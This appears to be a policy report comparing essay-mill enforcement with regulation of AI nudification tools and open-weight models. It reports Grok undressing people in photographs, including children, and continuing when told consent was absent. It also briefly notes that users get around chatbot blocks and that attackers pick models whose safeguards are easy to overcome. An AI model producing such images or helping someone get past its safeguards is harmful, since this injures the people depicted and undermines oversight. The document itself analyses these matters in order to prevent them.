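The operator of assignmenthelp4you.com never answered the Australian government's emails, while the nudification services were more responsive. One likely reason is that they faced a bigger threat. The provider that withdrew in June 2026 risked a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million, about 60 times the maximum for a company under Australia's essay mill law. eSafety could also have ordered search engines to stop listing its service.

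These businesses may also lose little by leaving. The three services that withdrew from Australia in 2025 were among the most widely used in the world, so Australia's 100,000 monthly visits were probably a small part of their traffic. The essay mills that reportedly left Ireland may have done so for the same reason. Leaving a territory as large as the EU is less attractive.

### The new bans on the tools

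In February 2026 the British government proposed amending a crime bill to ban the tools themselves. Ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) explain in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the offence applies to anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers a tool that "a reasonable person would consider" to be for generating such images, or helping to generate them. The bill became law on 29 April, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

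Because the test is what a reasonable person would think, a prosecutor does not have to prove what the seller privately intended. This avoids the difficulty New Zealand had with essay mills. A notice telling users to get consent is also unlikely to outweigh a website that advertises undressing.

But the police have to find the seller, as they do under the English essay mill ban. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave them guidance on the new offence on 15 October. No prosecution is known, but the guidance is too recent for that to mean much.

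Under the EU's ban, providers may not offer AI systems in the EU that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that systems with sufficient technical safeguards are exempt. This exemption lets the ban cover general chatbots and image generators without outlawing all of them. If such a product lacks sufficient safeguards, only the part that generates the forbidden images is illegal.

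National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* adds that victims and others can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the first morning of the ban. No authority could have completed a case by then, so it was too early to judge whether the ban works. But the sites' suppliers had not left on their own, although the EU had agreed on the ban in July and given companies until December to adapt.

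The sites appear to have responded to the law mainly with tick boxes and pop-up warnings in which users confirm that they have consent, similar to an essay mill's "research only" notice. To test whether the sites enforced these notices, Mantzarlis's publication, Indicator, uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten of them. No site rejected the picture for its content, and six produced a nude version.

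Because the person in the test picture did not exist and so could not refuse consent, a site could claim that it would have blocked a picture of a real person. Researchers can't easily check that claim without doing to a real person what the law forbids. Indicator suggested giving regulators full access to how the sites process photographs, or allowing tests with pictures that volunteers donate.

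### Grok, the supplier everyone could find

The largest controversy involved Grok, a chatbot made by one of Elon Musk's companies and built into his social network, X. In late 2025 users discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs, including children. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. People in "minimal attire" appeared in 53% of the images it examined, according to Computer Weekly, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. The figures include swimwear and underwear and don't show who had consented, so they are a better measure of how many images were sexualised than of how many were illegal.

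Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. An early change by Grok's developer, xAI, left the feature available to paying users. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, called this "an insult" (NEN, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*). By 15 January X had told Ofcom that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026).

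X announced a fix ten days after the regulator first wrote to it. No authority had needed to trace the owner or persuade a registrar to help. X also had much more to lose than a small site, including its advertisers and its place in the app stores. The European Commission and Britain's data protection regulator soon opened investigations too.

Grok may have continued to produce sexualised images after the announcement. Reuters found that it still did so when asked, even when users said the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The article is from October but does not date the test, so it is unclear how Grok was behaving by then.

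The formal case has been much slower. On 14 October, nine months after opening its investigation, Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had also found that some accounts could see pornography on X without an age check, a flaw that X fixed and that had no direct connection with the Grok reports. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) contains no finding on whether X broke the law. If Ofcom finds that it did, it could fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

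A week later Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that X "has changed", according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He offered it as an example of regulation that changes behaviour. He may not have meant Grok, because X had also become faster at reviewing reports of hate and terrorist content.

The case also exposed a gap in Britain's Online Safety Act, which mostly regulates what users show each other and what search engines find. The Act usually doesn't cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one person unless the picture is pornographic, and then the main requirement is an age check. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could investigate how users shared images on X, but not the separate Grok app's creation of illegal images. Parliament has since passed legislation to bring chatbots under the rules on illegal content.

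Chegg is the nearest equivalent to X in the essay trade. The Australian regulator won a penalty against Chegg almost four and a half years after the first contravention, whereas X announced its changes within weeks of the first reports. X probably acted quickly more because of public anger than because of the law, since nobody has yet established that it broke the law.

### App stores, hosts and search engines

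Nudification services depend on large companies just as essay mills do. On the day the EU ban began, Indicator found the leading websites still relying on companies such as Google and Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites. At least two of the sites appeared to send users' photographs to an open-weight model. Indicator also found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the sites, even though Meta had sued an app maker over this kind of advertising in 2025.

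Nudification tools also reach customers through apps, although Apple and Google both prohibit such apps in their stores. In July 2026, Chiu demanded that Apple remove eight apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). Three months later, researchers using test accounts for a 13-year-old boy found 135 apps that could undress people or put them in sexual videos. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reports that these apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue.

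Those totals are a poor measure of the trade. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) names Grok as one of the apps behind the revenue figure, and most people do not subscribe to Grok to undress somebody, so the figure includes a great deal of revenue from ordinary use. The number of apps is more informative, and suggests that a list of 13 covered only a small part of the problem, even allowing for the broader definition used in the later search.

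Removing an app also stops new downloads without disabling the copies people already have. After Apple and Google took down some of the apps, the copies on the researchers' test phones kept working. Existing users would be affected only if the service behind the app shut down or lost access to the computers that generate its images.

Search engines have a similar lag. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, found that Google still returned 47 records relating to members of European parliaments from a large fake pornography site more than a month after the site was seized.

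On the first day of the ban, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to limit these apps. It can do this under the Digital Services Act without first finding the app makers. This is more pressure than any government outside Australia has put on intermediaries over essay mills, but by early December the Commission had only asked for information.

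### Does a victim who complains make enforcement easier?

The target of a fake nude has a strong reason to come forward, unlike an essay mill's customer, who shares the guilt and has every reason to keep quiet. Her complaint often doesn't lead to the provider, though, because she may know which classmate shared the picture but not which website made it. Chiu told Indicator that the website was nearly impossible to determine, and that this was part of the reason victims had found virtually no legal recourse.

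His own case began with a newspaper article, not a complaint. Two of his lawyers, both mothers of teenage daughters, read about girls who had been targeted and texted him the article over a weekend. Journalists also prompted the New Zealand investigation of Assignment4U. In San Francisco, victims gave the lawyers a reason to care, and the evidence came from the websites.

Rules that depend on complaints can leave most of the work to the person harmed. The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours, but only after someone reports it. Britain has adopted the same deadline. A deadline can spare a victim weeks of pleading with a website, and neither essay mill laws nor bans on the tools offer a comparable remedy. However, someone has to find the image first, and removing it leaves the tool that made it online.

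Finding the images is hard even for experts. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, who appeared in or were associated with deepfake pornography. Eight members, all women, had manipulated images still online. Other pages put a politician's biography or portrait beside a link to a tool, so they contained nothing fake to report yet. Shultz and colleagues want regulators to act on their own initiative and judge themselves by prevention rather than by takedowns.

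Shultz's earlier audit covered 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU and linked 138 women and nine men to such material. Members in countries with deepfake laws were no less exposed than others. Shultz treats this as a sign of weak enforcement, which it could be. But the comparison would probably look much the same even if a national law worked well at home, because people can make and host the images abroad. Countries may also legislate because they already have a serious problem.

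### Punishing users as well as suppliers

Essay mill laws do not punish students, but lawmakers have been much more willing to punish people who make fake nudes. In Britain, it has been a crime since 6 February 2026 to create an intimate image of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to do so. People who use undressing apps are often much easier to find than the supplier, as the Spanish case showed.

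One user was ordered to pay more than the combined penalties of the two providers whose penalties are public. In September 2025 an Australian court ordered that person to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfakes of Australian women, according to eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women*. The providers' penalties, a US$100,000 settlement in San Francisco and £55,000 in British fines, come to roughly A$260,000 together, and Chegg paid more than the user or either provider.

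Suing a persistent adult offender is easy to justify, but prosecuting schoolchildren is harder to justify because it deals with one incident at a time and leaves the same tool available to the next 14-year-old. The threat of punishment might still deter some children if they know that making the image is a crime. Nobody appears to have tested whether they know this, as the Deakin researchers tested students' knowledge of the law on essay mills.

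### Does a narrow offence help?

A narrow ban on nudification tools should be easier to enforce than a ban on academic help, but there is almost no evidence yet. Every closure described here came before the British and EU bans had produced any cases. San Francisco relied on laws against deepfake and child pornography and on California's unfair competition law. Australia used its codes and standards for online services, and Ofcom used the rules on age checks. New Zealand's police similarly used a law on the proceeds of crime to pursue an essay mill.

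The lack of a respectable use did help in other ways. Chegg could point to an honour code and to subscribers who used its answers to study. The operator of a website that advertises undressing has little defence, and several of the companies San Francisco sued have not offered one. A regulator that drives such a site out of the country also has few honest customers to worry about. The American case did raise some concern about free speech. The Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reported lawyers' warnings that such lawsuits could lead to broader constitutional challenges. Settlements and default judgments don't resolve the constitutional question.

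The offence is less narrow when it applies to general products. An image generator that can draw a person at the beach may also be able to draw that person naked, so the EU has to decide how reliable the generator's safeguards must be. OpenAI and Google block requests for such images, but Köver notes that users can get around the blocks. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027. The ban's exception for systems with safeguards resembles the safe harbour that Gaumann and Veale proposed for the essay mill laws.

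### Public support and money

Strong public support has sped up lawmaking. England's essay mill ban became law five years after Lord Storey's amendment, while the British ban on nudification tools became law about two months after ministers explained their amendment. The EU agreed on its ban within seven months of the Grok scandal. In February 2026 a group of internet safety organisations called for a complete ban, including Thorn, a child protection charity that rarely calls for a complete ban on any technology.

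Mantzarlis cites a survey for UNICEF in which 1.2 million children across 11 countries said somebody had targeted them with a fake nude. That figure is presumably scaled up from a sample to the whole population.

Support has also brought regulators more staff. Ofcom has added 450 people as its online safety work has grown, according to Cheshire, and Germany's regulator has received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties. These people do much besides pursuing nudification services, but Australia's whole budget for action against academic cheating would pay for only a small fraction of Ofcom's new staff.

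Australia's essay mill programme has still covered far more sites, though, with 475 blocked by June 2025. Actions against nudification services have concentrated on about two dozen of the largest. That may be the better use of investigators' time, provided that customers don't just move to smaller sites.

### What visits show so far

The available figures suggest that visitors moved to other sites. San Francisco's 16 original targets together averaged about 33 million visits a month in the first half of 2024. The ten leading sites had more than 38 million in October 2026, even though most of the original targets had closed or stopped serving California. The two lists contain different sites, and the counts may come from different methods. Demand might also have grown much more without the lawsuits. But these numbers make a large and lasting worldwide fall in traffic seem unlikely.

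Visits are also an imperfect measure of harm, and the totals leave out apps, general chatbots such as Grok, and people who generate images on their own computers. There are no known figures for the websites' revenue before and after enforcement.

The EU ban offers a better chance to measure an effect than any essay mill law did. Before it began, people in the EU were making 6.3 million visits a month to the ten biggest sites, and people elsewhere about 32 million. If the ban works, EU visits should fall compared with visits from the rest of the world. Some of that fall would come from users disguising their location or moving to sites too new to be on the list, so researchers would have to check for a matching rise in visits from outside the EU and keep adding new sites. Surveys that ask teenagers in several countries whether anyone has made a fake nude of them would measure the effect even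 better.

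## Can a ban reach open-weight models?

A ban can reach the companies that train open-weight models and the services that help people find and run them, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. In 2025 Civitai, a website for sharing image models, deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, but users put more than 5,000 of them on another site. Rules that apply before a release look more promising, because few companies can train a leading AI model, whereas almost anyone can open an essay mill. But those companies are in several countries, and a rule that binds only some of them leaves the others free to publish.

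### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can keep changing it. It can close an account, add a filter or withdraw the product from a group of users, as Character.AI did with teenagers. X could change what Grok did for everyone because every request to Grok went through its maker's computers.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these options. Anyone can copy the files, and deleting the originals leaves the copies intact. The developer has no record of what people ask the model to do, because the model runs on users' machines. Users can also remove or weaken many of its built-in safeguards. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but the developer has no practical way to notice a breach. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls such terms "effectively unenforceable".

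Someone who can download a model may not be able to run it. The image models on Civitai run on a good home computer. Amazon's coding model Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026). Even at one byte per parameter, the weights would fill about 1,100 gigabytes of memory. Most people who want to use Ergo will therefore rent computers or pay a company to run it for them, and that company can keep records and close accounts. In this respect, the largest open-weight models are more like an ordinary online service than the small ones are.

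### Where the law can act

Several parties handle an open-weight model before it harms anyone. Kamachee and colleagues describe a chain that runs from the developer through hosting sites to people who modify the model, often upload their own versions, and build apps on them. Cloud providers supply the computers for many of those apps, and payment companies collect the money.

| Control point | What a law could require | What it would miss |
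|---|---|---|
| **Developer, before release** | Filter the training data, test the model, delay or cancel the release | Models already public, and developers in other countries |
| **Hosting site** | Remove models made for abuse and reject new copies | Copies on other sites and on private computers |
| **Cloud provider** | Drop customers who run abusive services | Models small enough to run at home |
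| **App maker** | Refuse harmful requests | People who use the model without an app |
| **Payment company** | Stop serving sites and apps that break the law | Anything people share for free |

The last four control points work like action against an essay mill's intermediaries. They make a harmful model harder to find, run or sell, but a person who already has the files doesn't need any of these companies.

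Cloud providers can help enforce a ban because they can see what their machines produce. Civitai once relied on OctoML to generate pictures for its users on Amazon's servers. OctoML's executives said some of these pictures "could be categorized as child pornography", according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. The two companies tightened their controls after 404 Media's investigation. If the same users had downloaded the models and run them at home, OctoML could not have seen or stopped what they generated.

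Many people seem to prefer a service that runs the model for them. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected 23,947 image models whose makers advertised them for uses that major hosting sites prohibit or restrict. Two companies offered 3,930 of these models as online services, with no download needed. The advertised uses include legal pornography and pictures of copyrighted cartoon characters, so a government would have reason to ban only some of the models. But regulating two companies is far easier than finding everyone who has downloaded a file. The companies don't publish how often customers use the models, so it is unclear how much abuse regulating them would prevent.

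### Deepfake models on Civitai

Many of the models on Civitai are adapters, small files that change what a larger base model produces. An adapter might let the base model reproduce a style of drawing or a particular person's face. Three researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute set out to measure how many of these models reproduced real people.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai that their makers had tagged "Celebrity" between the site's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Some of the people depicted were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a separate sample from Civitai and Hugging Face, another large hosting site, the researchers identified 2,083 deepfake models, 96% of which depicted women.

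It is harder to say how many of these models people used to make fake nudes. Makers had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Civitai's rules probably explain some of the difference. They banned sexual images of real people on the site but did not clearly ban models that could generate them, so a maker could comply by choosing innocent sample pictures. The downloads also don't show how much harm followed, because one person might make thousands of pictures with a model and another might never open it. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that figures on this are unlikely to become available, because people use the models on their own computers.

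A small number of very active users made a large share of the models. One account had uploaded 975, while about half of the 2,804 accounts had uploaded just one. Banning the busiest accounts would therefore have slowed the supply, but it would not have made the skill rare. Some makers said they needed only about 20 photographs, and according to one tutorial, a powerful home computer could produce results in 15 minutes.

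### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Payment companies forced Civitai to tighten its rules. In April 2025 it banned several kinds of extreme content and stopped users from earning money from pictures of real people, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. These changes evidently did not satisfy its card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that customers would be unable to pay by card from 23 May. The same month, Civitai banned models of real people altogether, blaming both payment companies and new AI laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

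The threat of losing card payments achieved what complaints about deepfakes had not. It was also less discriminating than a court order, because a payment company can drop a website without showing that anything on it is illegal or giving its lawful users a hearing.

Civitai gave uploaders "a short period of time" before deleting the models. Other users were already organising to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes a chat group with hundreds of members who were re-uploading deleted models, some with software that copied them in batches. They gave the files generic names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face would find nothing. People could find a particular model through a separate website that linked to the copy.

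The 5,000 copies that 404 Media found were about a tenth of the models Civitai had deleted. That fraction is a poor measure of the displacement rate because it counts models, not users, and one copy can supply everyone who can find it. The volunteers may also have saved the most popular models first, and other models may survive on private computers.

The archive had been growing before that ban. In Wang and colleagues' data, 79% of the models that appeared on the archive site in April 2025 arrived on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. They describe this as a sudden migration. But the site exists to copy models from elsewhere, so the spike could be one large import by its operators, with few developers deciding to move. New models of this kind on Civitai itself barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May, so the models were now available on both sites.

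Wang and colleagues found 8,318 models on the archive site. By May 2026, 997 of them had disappeared from Civitai but were still available on the archive. The archive publishes no content policy, but it relies heavily on Hugging Face for storage, which gives a regulator a large, well-known company to contact. The researchers traced 3,820 of the archive's files to just 424 Hugging Face accounts.

Hugging Face could look for these files without opening or testing each one. Every exact copy of a file has the same hash, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, and Civitai already used hashes to label its models. Wang and colleagues suggest that hosting sites share the hashes of models they remove. Changing a file even slightly gives it a new hash, so this would catch only unaltered copies. Most of the volunteers' copies were probably unaltered, since the lookup site used the same hashes to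 help people find them.

The ban probably did make deepfake models harder to find. Wang and colleagues found only 935 models of real people on the eight sites they searched, compared with the tens of thousands that Hawkins and colleagues had found on Civitai alone. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Hawkins and colleagues could list every model with a particular tag, while Wang and colleagues searched for keywords and could easily miss a file called "Test model". But a casual user, such as a teenager with a passing impulse to make a fake nude, could miss that file too. Many Civitai users moved to Tensor.Art, which Kamachee and colleagues report also moderates sexual content.

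### What a developer can do before release

A developer can reduce some kinds of misuse by leaving harmful material out of the training data. A model trained without any pornography can't produce it until someone trains the model further. People can do this, as the adapters show, but it takes more effort than using a model that was trained on pornography from the start.

The best evidence comes from Stable Diffusion, a family of image models made by the British company Stability AI. The company trained the first version, released in August 2022, on images from the web that included pornography. It filtered adult content out of the training data for version 2, released that November, and users complained loudly. Kamachee and colleagues believe the company trained on adult content again for SDXL, the successor to version 2 released in July 2023, though Stability AI did not say so.

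Kamachee and colleagues then counted the sexually tagged adaptations on Civitai and found 37,075 for version 1, only 186 for version 2 and 19,015 for SDXL. Most of the drop from version 1 to version 2 occurred because people mostly ignored version 2, rather than because of filtering. For every 100 ordinary adaptations, there were 49 sexual ones for version 1 and 20 for version 2. On those ratios, people also made about 80 times fewer ordinary adaptations of version 2.

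So filtering may have cut the sexual share of all adaptations by about half, from 33% to 17%, though changes in the model's design could account for part of that. The rest of the fall came from people using other versions, which they could do because version 1 was still available to download. The filter would probably have achieved far more if Stability AI had applied it to the first release.

Few developers appear to have learned from this. Kamachee and colleagues checked the technical reports for ten popular families of open-weight video models. No report described testing whether a model remained safe after others retrained it, or mentioned a staged release, in which a developer first gives people limited access to see how they misuse the model. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and got one brief reply.

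A law could make these steps compulsory or make developers liable for skipping them. Under Arkansas's Act 827 of April 2025, for example, the state's attorney general can sue the developer of an image generator used to create deepfakes if the developer did not have "reasonable safeguards". The EU's ban on undressing tools also excuses products with sufficient safeguards. For an open-weight model, a court would have to decide whether a safeguard is reasonable if users can remove it. If the answer is no, filtering the training data becomes much more important, and some models may be impossible to publish legally.

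### How close are open-weight models to closed ones?

How much these controls matter depends on what people can do with a downloaded model. Amazon (2026) published test results for Ergo and other open-weight models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot and Large 4 from the French company Mistral. It also compared them with two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The scores are percentages or points out of 100.

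| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Mistral Large 4 (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSWE**, public coding test | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| **AutomationBench-AA**, public test of AI agents | 73.3 | 70.0 | 57.8 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| **FMR-Bench**, Amazon's private software test | 58.6 | 65.4 | 39.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| **Terminal-Bench Science** | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 61.2 | 67.9 |

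The best open-weight models beat both closed ones on the first two tests but were well behind on the other two, possibly because developers can tune a model for public tests, while Amazon says it kept the data for its private test out of training. Amazon had a reason to show Ergo ahead of Kimi on the private test, but no reason to exaggerate the lead of Anthropic and OpenAI. The table leaves out some newer closed models, so the full gap is probably larger.

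Ergo beat the closed companies' previous models on Amazon's private test, scoring 65.4 against 55.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 40.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. So anyone can now download a model that is better at this kind of work than those leading companies sold a generation earlier. A closed company's refusal still matters for the hardest scientific and technical tasks, but a user refused help with routine programming can find another model that is about as good.

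### What attackers use

Cybercriminals already exploit this. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with AI. Its officials said attackers were combining automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The resellers sell access to a company's model without its permission.

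Attackers often manage without the best models. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said that many groups used older models, such as those from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, because the models' safeguards were easy to overcome. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the software very basic instructions, and it found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

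This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to prevent cyberattacks by restricting the leading products. But the NCSC's finding is limited evidence of displacement. The officials did not say what shares of attackers used open models and resold access. They also did not say whether the attackers had tried a restricted product first or had just chosen the cheapest option. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC also said the tools gave attackers "no new capability". The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and ordinary security measures would have stopped nearly all of them.

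A company whose model is being resold can look for suspicious accounts and close them, and the reseller then has to get new ones. No one can cut off access to a model that has already been downloaded, but an attacker who rents computers to run it still depends on a cloud provider, which could close the attacker's account if it noticed the abuse.

### Does it help that so few companies can train a leading model?

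Teresios Bundi could run his ghostwriting business from a rented house, but training a leading AI model takes vast numbers of specialised chips and a team of experts, so there are far fewer developers of such models than essay mills. The Australian regulator's database once held 2,333 suspected cheating sites, while Amazon's comparison includes seven open-weight models, counting its own. A regulator can keep track of seven developers and write to each of them before a release.

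The most important difference between the two problems is that a government can regulate an AI developer while there is still only one copy of the model, held by a company with a known address and a lot to lose. Governments could act against essay mills only after they had opened, and new ones kept appearing.

The image models offer some support for the idea that a few developers matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues identified the base model for 22,135 of the models in their collection. About 79% of these came from three families, all derived from Stability AI's releases. No regulator could realistically have supervised the thousands of people who made the adaptations, but one company's decision about its training data affected most of what they produced.

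One reason for caution, however, is that the number of capable developers can grow quickly, and a rule has to bind each new one. According to Faisal, Amazon assembled the team behind Ergo only 11 months before it released the model. A small start-up could not easily repeat this, because Amazon had money, its own chips and experience with earlier models.

As chips and training methods improve, building a model with any given level of ability becomes cheaper. A rule that covers only the most expensive training runs will eventually miss models as capable as the ones that first worried the government. If legislators lower the cost threshold to keep up, they will have to supervise universities and small companies too.

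A developer can also save effort through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights, only its answers, which it may be able to buy like any other customer. So even if every leading company keeps its weights private, some of their models' abilities may later appear in an open-weight model. A company can watch for customers who request suspiciously large numbers of answers, but its rivals can spread their requests over many accounts.

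Location is the hardest problem. The strongest open-weight model in most of Amazon's tests is Chinese, and another is French. The leading video model for sexual content is Wan, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. It accounted for 40% of the search results that Kamachee and colleagues found in sexual Reddit communities, compared with 16% in ordinary ones. Alibaba's technical report devotes one sentence to filtering out inappropriate content. An Arkansas court could probably do little about that, even though Alibaba, unlike most essay mills, is a known company that does business around the world.

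A single failure also matters more than it did with essay mills. A regulator that overlooks a cheating website can block it the next month, but a dangerous model remains available for good once its weights are released.

An open-weight model does become outdated, though, which helps a great deal with some harms. A model that could break into computers in 2026 may achieve much less in 2028 if companies have fixed the weaknesses it can find. A rule that only delays the release of such a model by a year could therefore prevent damage, provided that people use the year to strengthen their defences. A delay helps much less with deepfakes, because a fake nude from an old model can humiliate someone just as badly. Restricting models before release came too late for still images, but it may be worth trying for abilities that no open-weight model has yet.

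Such a rule would need agreement between at least the United States, China and the European Union to work for long. Otherwise, a country that restricts its own developers may simply shift users to foreign models, much as XVideos and XNXX gained viewers when Pornhub obeyed the law.

### China's draft export controls

China has taken a step towards controlling AI models before they leave the country, though mainly for its own security. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of exports that are banned or require permission. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 23 of them concern AI. The draft would ban exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information systems.

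The draft distinguishes between handing over technology and letting foreigners use it. It would cover a company that deploys a restricted model overseas, but not one that offers access through an API, a connection between computer systems, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). With an API, the weights stay in China, so the company can still change the model or cut off a customer.

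AsiaOne also reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. The exemption is sensible because a ban on exporting Kimi K3.1 Pro could not remove it from foreign computers. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. In principle, this would let Chinese officials examine a model before its release, when control is most useful.

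The draft is not a plan to stop open-weight releases. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics said that export control usually does not mean an export ban (China Money Network, *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology*, 2026). Officials described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country (Yicai Global, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, 2026). The ministries planned to publish a final version after public comment closed on 15 November. However, companies had to register some transfers in advance from the day the draft appeared (EconoTimes, *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access*, 2026).

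Chinese controls could still reduce the supply of strong open-weight models to the rest of the world. If licensing became slow or officials refused permission, foreign users would have to wait longer for the next Kimi model. But a licensing system designed to keep China's most valuable technology at home might still allow the export of a model that helps people make deepfakes in Britain.

### The case for open weights

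Restricting open-weight models would also seriously hamper research. Researchers can examine the weights of an open model directly, retrain the model and repeat each other's experiments. With a closed model, they can study only what the company lets them see, and the company may change or withdraw the model halfway through their work. Much safety research, including tests of whether a safeguard survives retraining, depends on access to the weights.

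Open-weight models also give customers more choice. Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $3 per million output tokens on Amazon's own service. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, notes that customers who find this too expensive can download the weights from Hugging Face and run them on other hardware. If the developer of a closed model raises its price or changes its rules, customers who have built their business around it may have to accept the change.

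Another advantage of open-weight models is privacy, although the same privacy hides abusers. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to another company. Seewa AI's developer could read users' conversations, so those users would have been safer with a model on their own machines.

If only a few companies can offer powerful AI, they and the governments that regulate them can decide what everybody else may do with it. Open-weight models let people continue their work if a company refuses to serve their country, goes bankrupt or disapproves of a lawful use. This is a strong reason to be wary of any rule that requires developers to get official approval for every release.

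Most uses of these models also appear to be harmless. Of the 10,991 Stable Diffusion variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined, 7.3% were deepfake models and 3.7% were openly sexual. Among variants of Flux, a newer family of image models, 29% were deepfake models, which is alarming but still a minority. A ban on publishing the base models would have prevented the other uses along with the abuse.

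These benefits are easier to preserve under narrow rules than under a general ban. Leaving pornography out of the training data takes little away from a hospital or a programmer, although it affects adults who want to make lawful sexual images. Withholding a model because it is very good at finding security flaws gives up more of the benefits, because the people who fix those flaws could have used it too.

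Kamachee and colleagues similarly argue that developers can greatly reduce sexual deepfakes without keeping powerful open-weight models off the market. They consider such models probably inevitable and valuable for research. They also argue that one company's precautions can help even when another company takes none, because many of the people who make fake nudes are teenagers with little technical skill, and extra effort may be enough to put them off. For comparison, they cite research in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%.

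They also warn that some precautions cost small developers more than large ones. Alibaba can afford to run a model as a limited service for several months while its staff study how people misuse it. A university laboratory may be unable to run such a service, so a rule requiring one could leave open-weight models to the large companies whose power these models are supposed to limit.

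## What can be done when supply cannot be closed off?

Universities can make bought or chatbot-written essays less useful by requiring students to pass supervised tests in person. Australian universities are reorganising their degrees around such tests, and many universities elsewhere have stopped relying on software that tries to detect AI text. The tests take a lot of staff time and can exclude some students, and nobody has measured how much cheating they prevent.

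Governments and companies can protect the targets of AI misuse in a similar way, for example by fixing software before attackers exploit it. This works best when a defender can block an attack or repair the damage, and is much less reliable against something like a biological attack.

### How secure assessment works

The University of New South Wales (UNSW, 2026) counts supervised exams, oral assessments, laboratory work and placements as secure assessment if staff verify students' identities and manage the setting. Even if an essay mill stays in business, it can't sit such an exam for a student.

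Universities don't have to secure every task. The University of Sydney sorts its assessments into two "lanes": secure tasks, which staff supervise in person, and open tasks, such as essays and projects, in which students can use AI.

Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, distinguishes "friction", which makes an assignment harder but loses its effect as models improve, from "assurance", which depends much less on what AI can't yet do. For example, AI can easily describe Albert Bandura's social learning theory in 500 words. A lecturer could add friction by asking students to use two particular studies to compare the theory with a rival, then apply both to a new case, but AI can still draft a plausible answer. Having students also defend specific choices in a short oral exam adds assurance, because a chatbot's essay is no longer enough.

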